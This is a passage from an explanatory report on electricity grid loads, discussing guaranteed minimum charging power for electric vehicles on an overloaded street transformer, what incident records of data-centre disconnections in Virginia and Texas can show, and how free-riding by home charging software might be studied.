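The guaranteed minimum limits how much protection the rule can provide. On the street with the 50 kW transformer, limiting all ten chargers to 4.2 kW would cut the midnight load from 85 to 57 kW, which is still 14 percent above the transformer's capacity. Each car would take three hours and 20 minutes to charge instead of two, so it would normally still be ready by morning.

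The German limit also slows every owner's car equally, even though their needs differ. With a price for early charging, a nurse on night shifts could pay to start at full speed. Judging whether the loss of choice is worthwhile would require field data on how often operators use the limit and how many overloads it prevents. Published measurements are hard to find, as they are for the British delay.

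### What incident records can show

Incident records are good evidence of what automatic equipment did. In 2024, the voltage recordings timed each dip to the millisecond, and NERC learned about the counting schemes by talking to owners. Both sources were needed, because the recordings showed when demand disappeared but not why it stayed off.

Such records provide much less evidence about incentives. They cover events in which something went wrong and rarely include the reasons some equipment stayed connected. In July 2026, the two main data-centre areas in Northern Virginia had a combined maximum demand of about 6,400 MW, so some sites may have stayed connected while others disconnected. Comparing the two groups' equipment, costs and contracts would provide better evidence of free-riding than the total load that disconnected.

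The Texas records also cover events with different causes. Gravois (2026), in *ERCOT Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements (Proposed)*, notes that three of the events since 2023 involved a single industrial customer with motor drives, not a group of data centres. Those three therefore can't have been coordination failures among many sites.

There seems to be no comparable public record for learning agents in homes. An overloaded street transformer has only local effects, so it doesn't lead to a national investigation. A utility may have the meter readings, while the charger's manufacturer knows its software's objective. To identify free-riding, researchers would need to combine both with the owners' bills.
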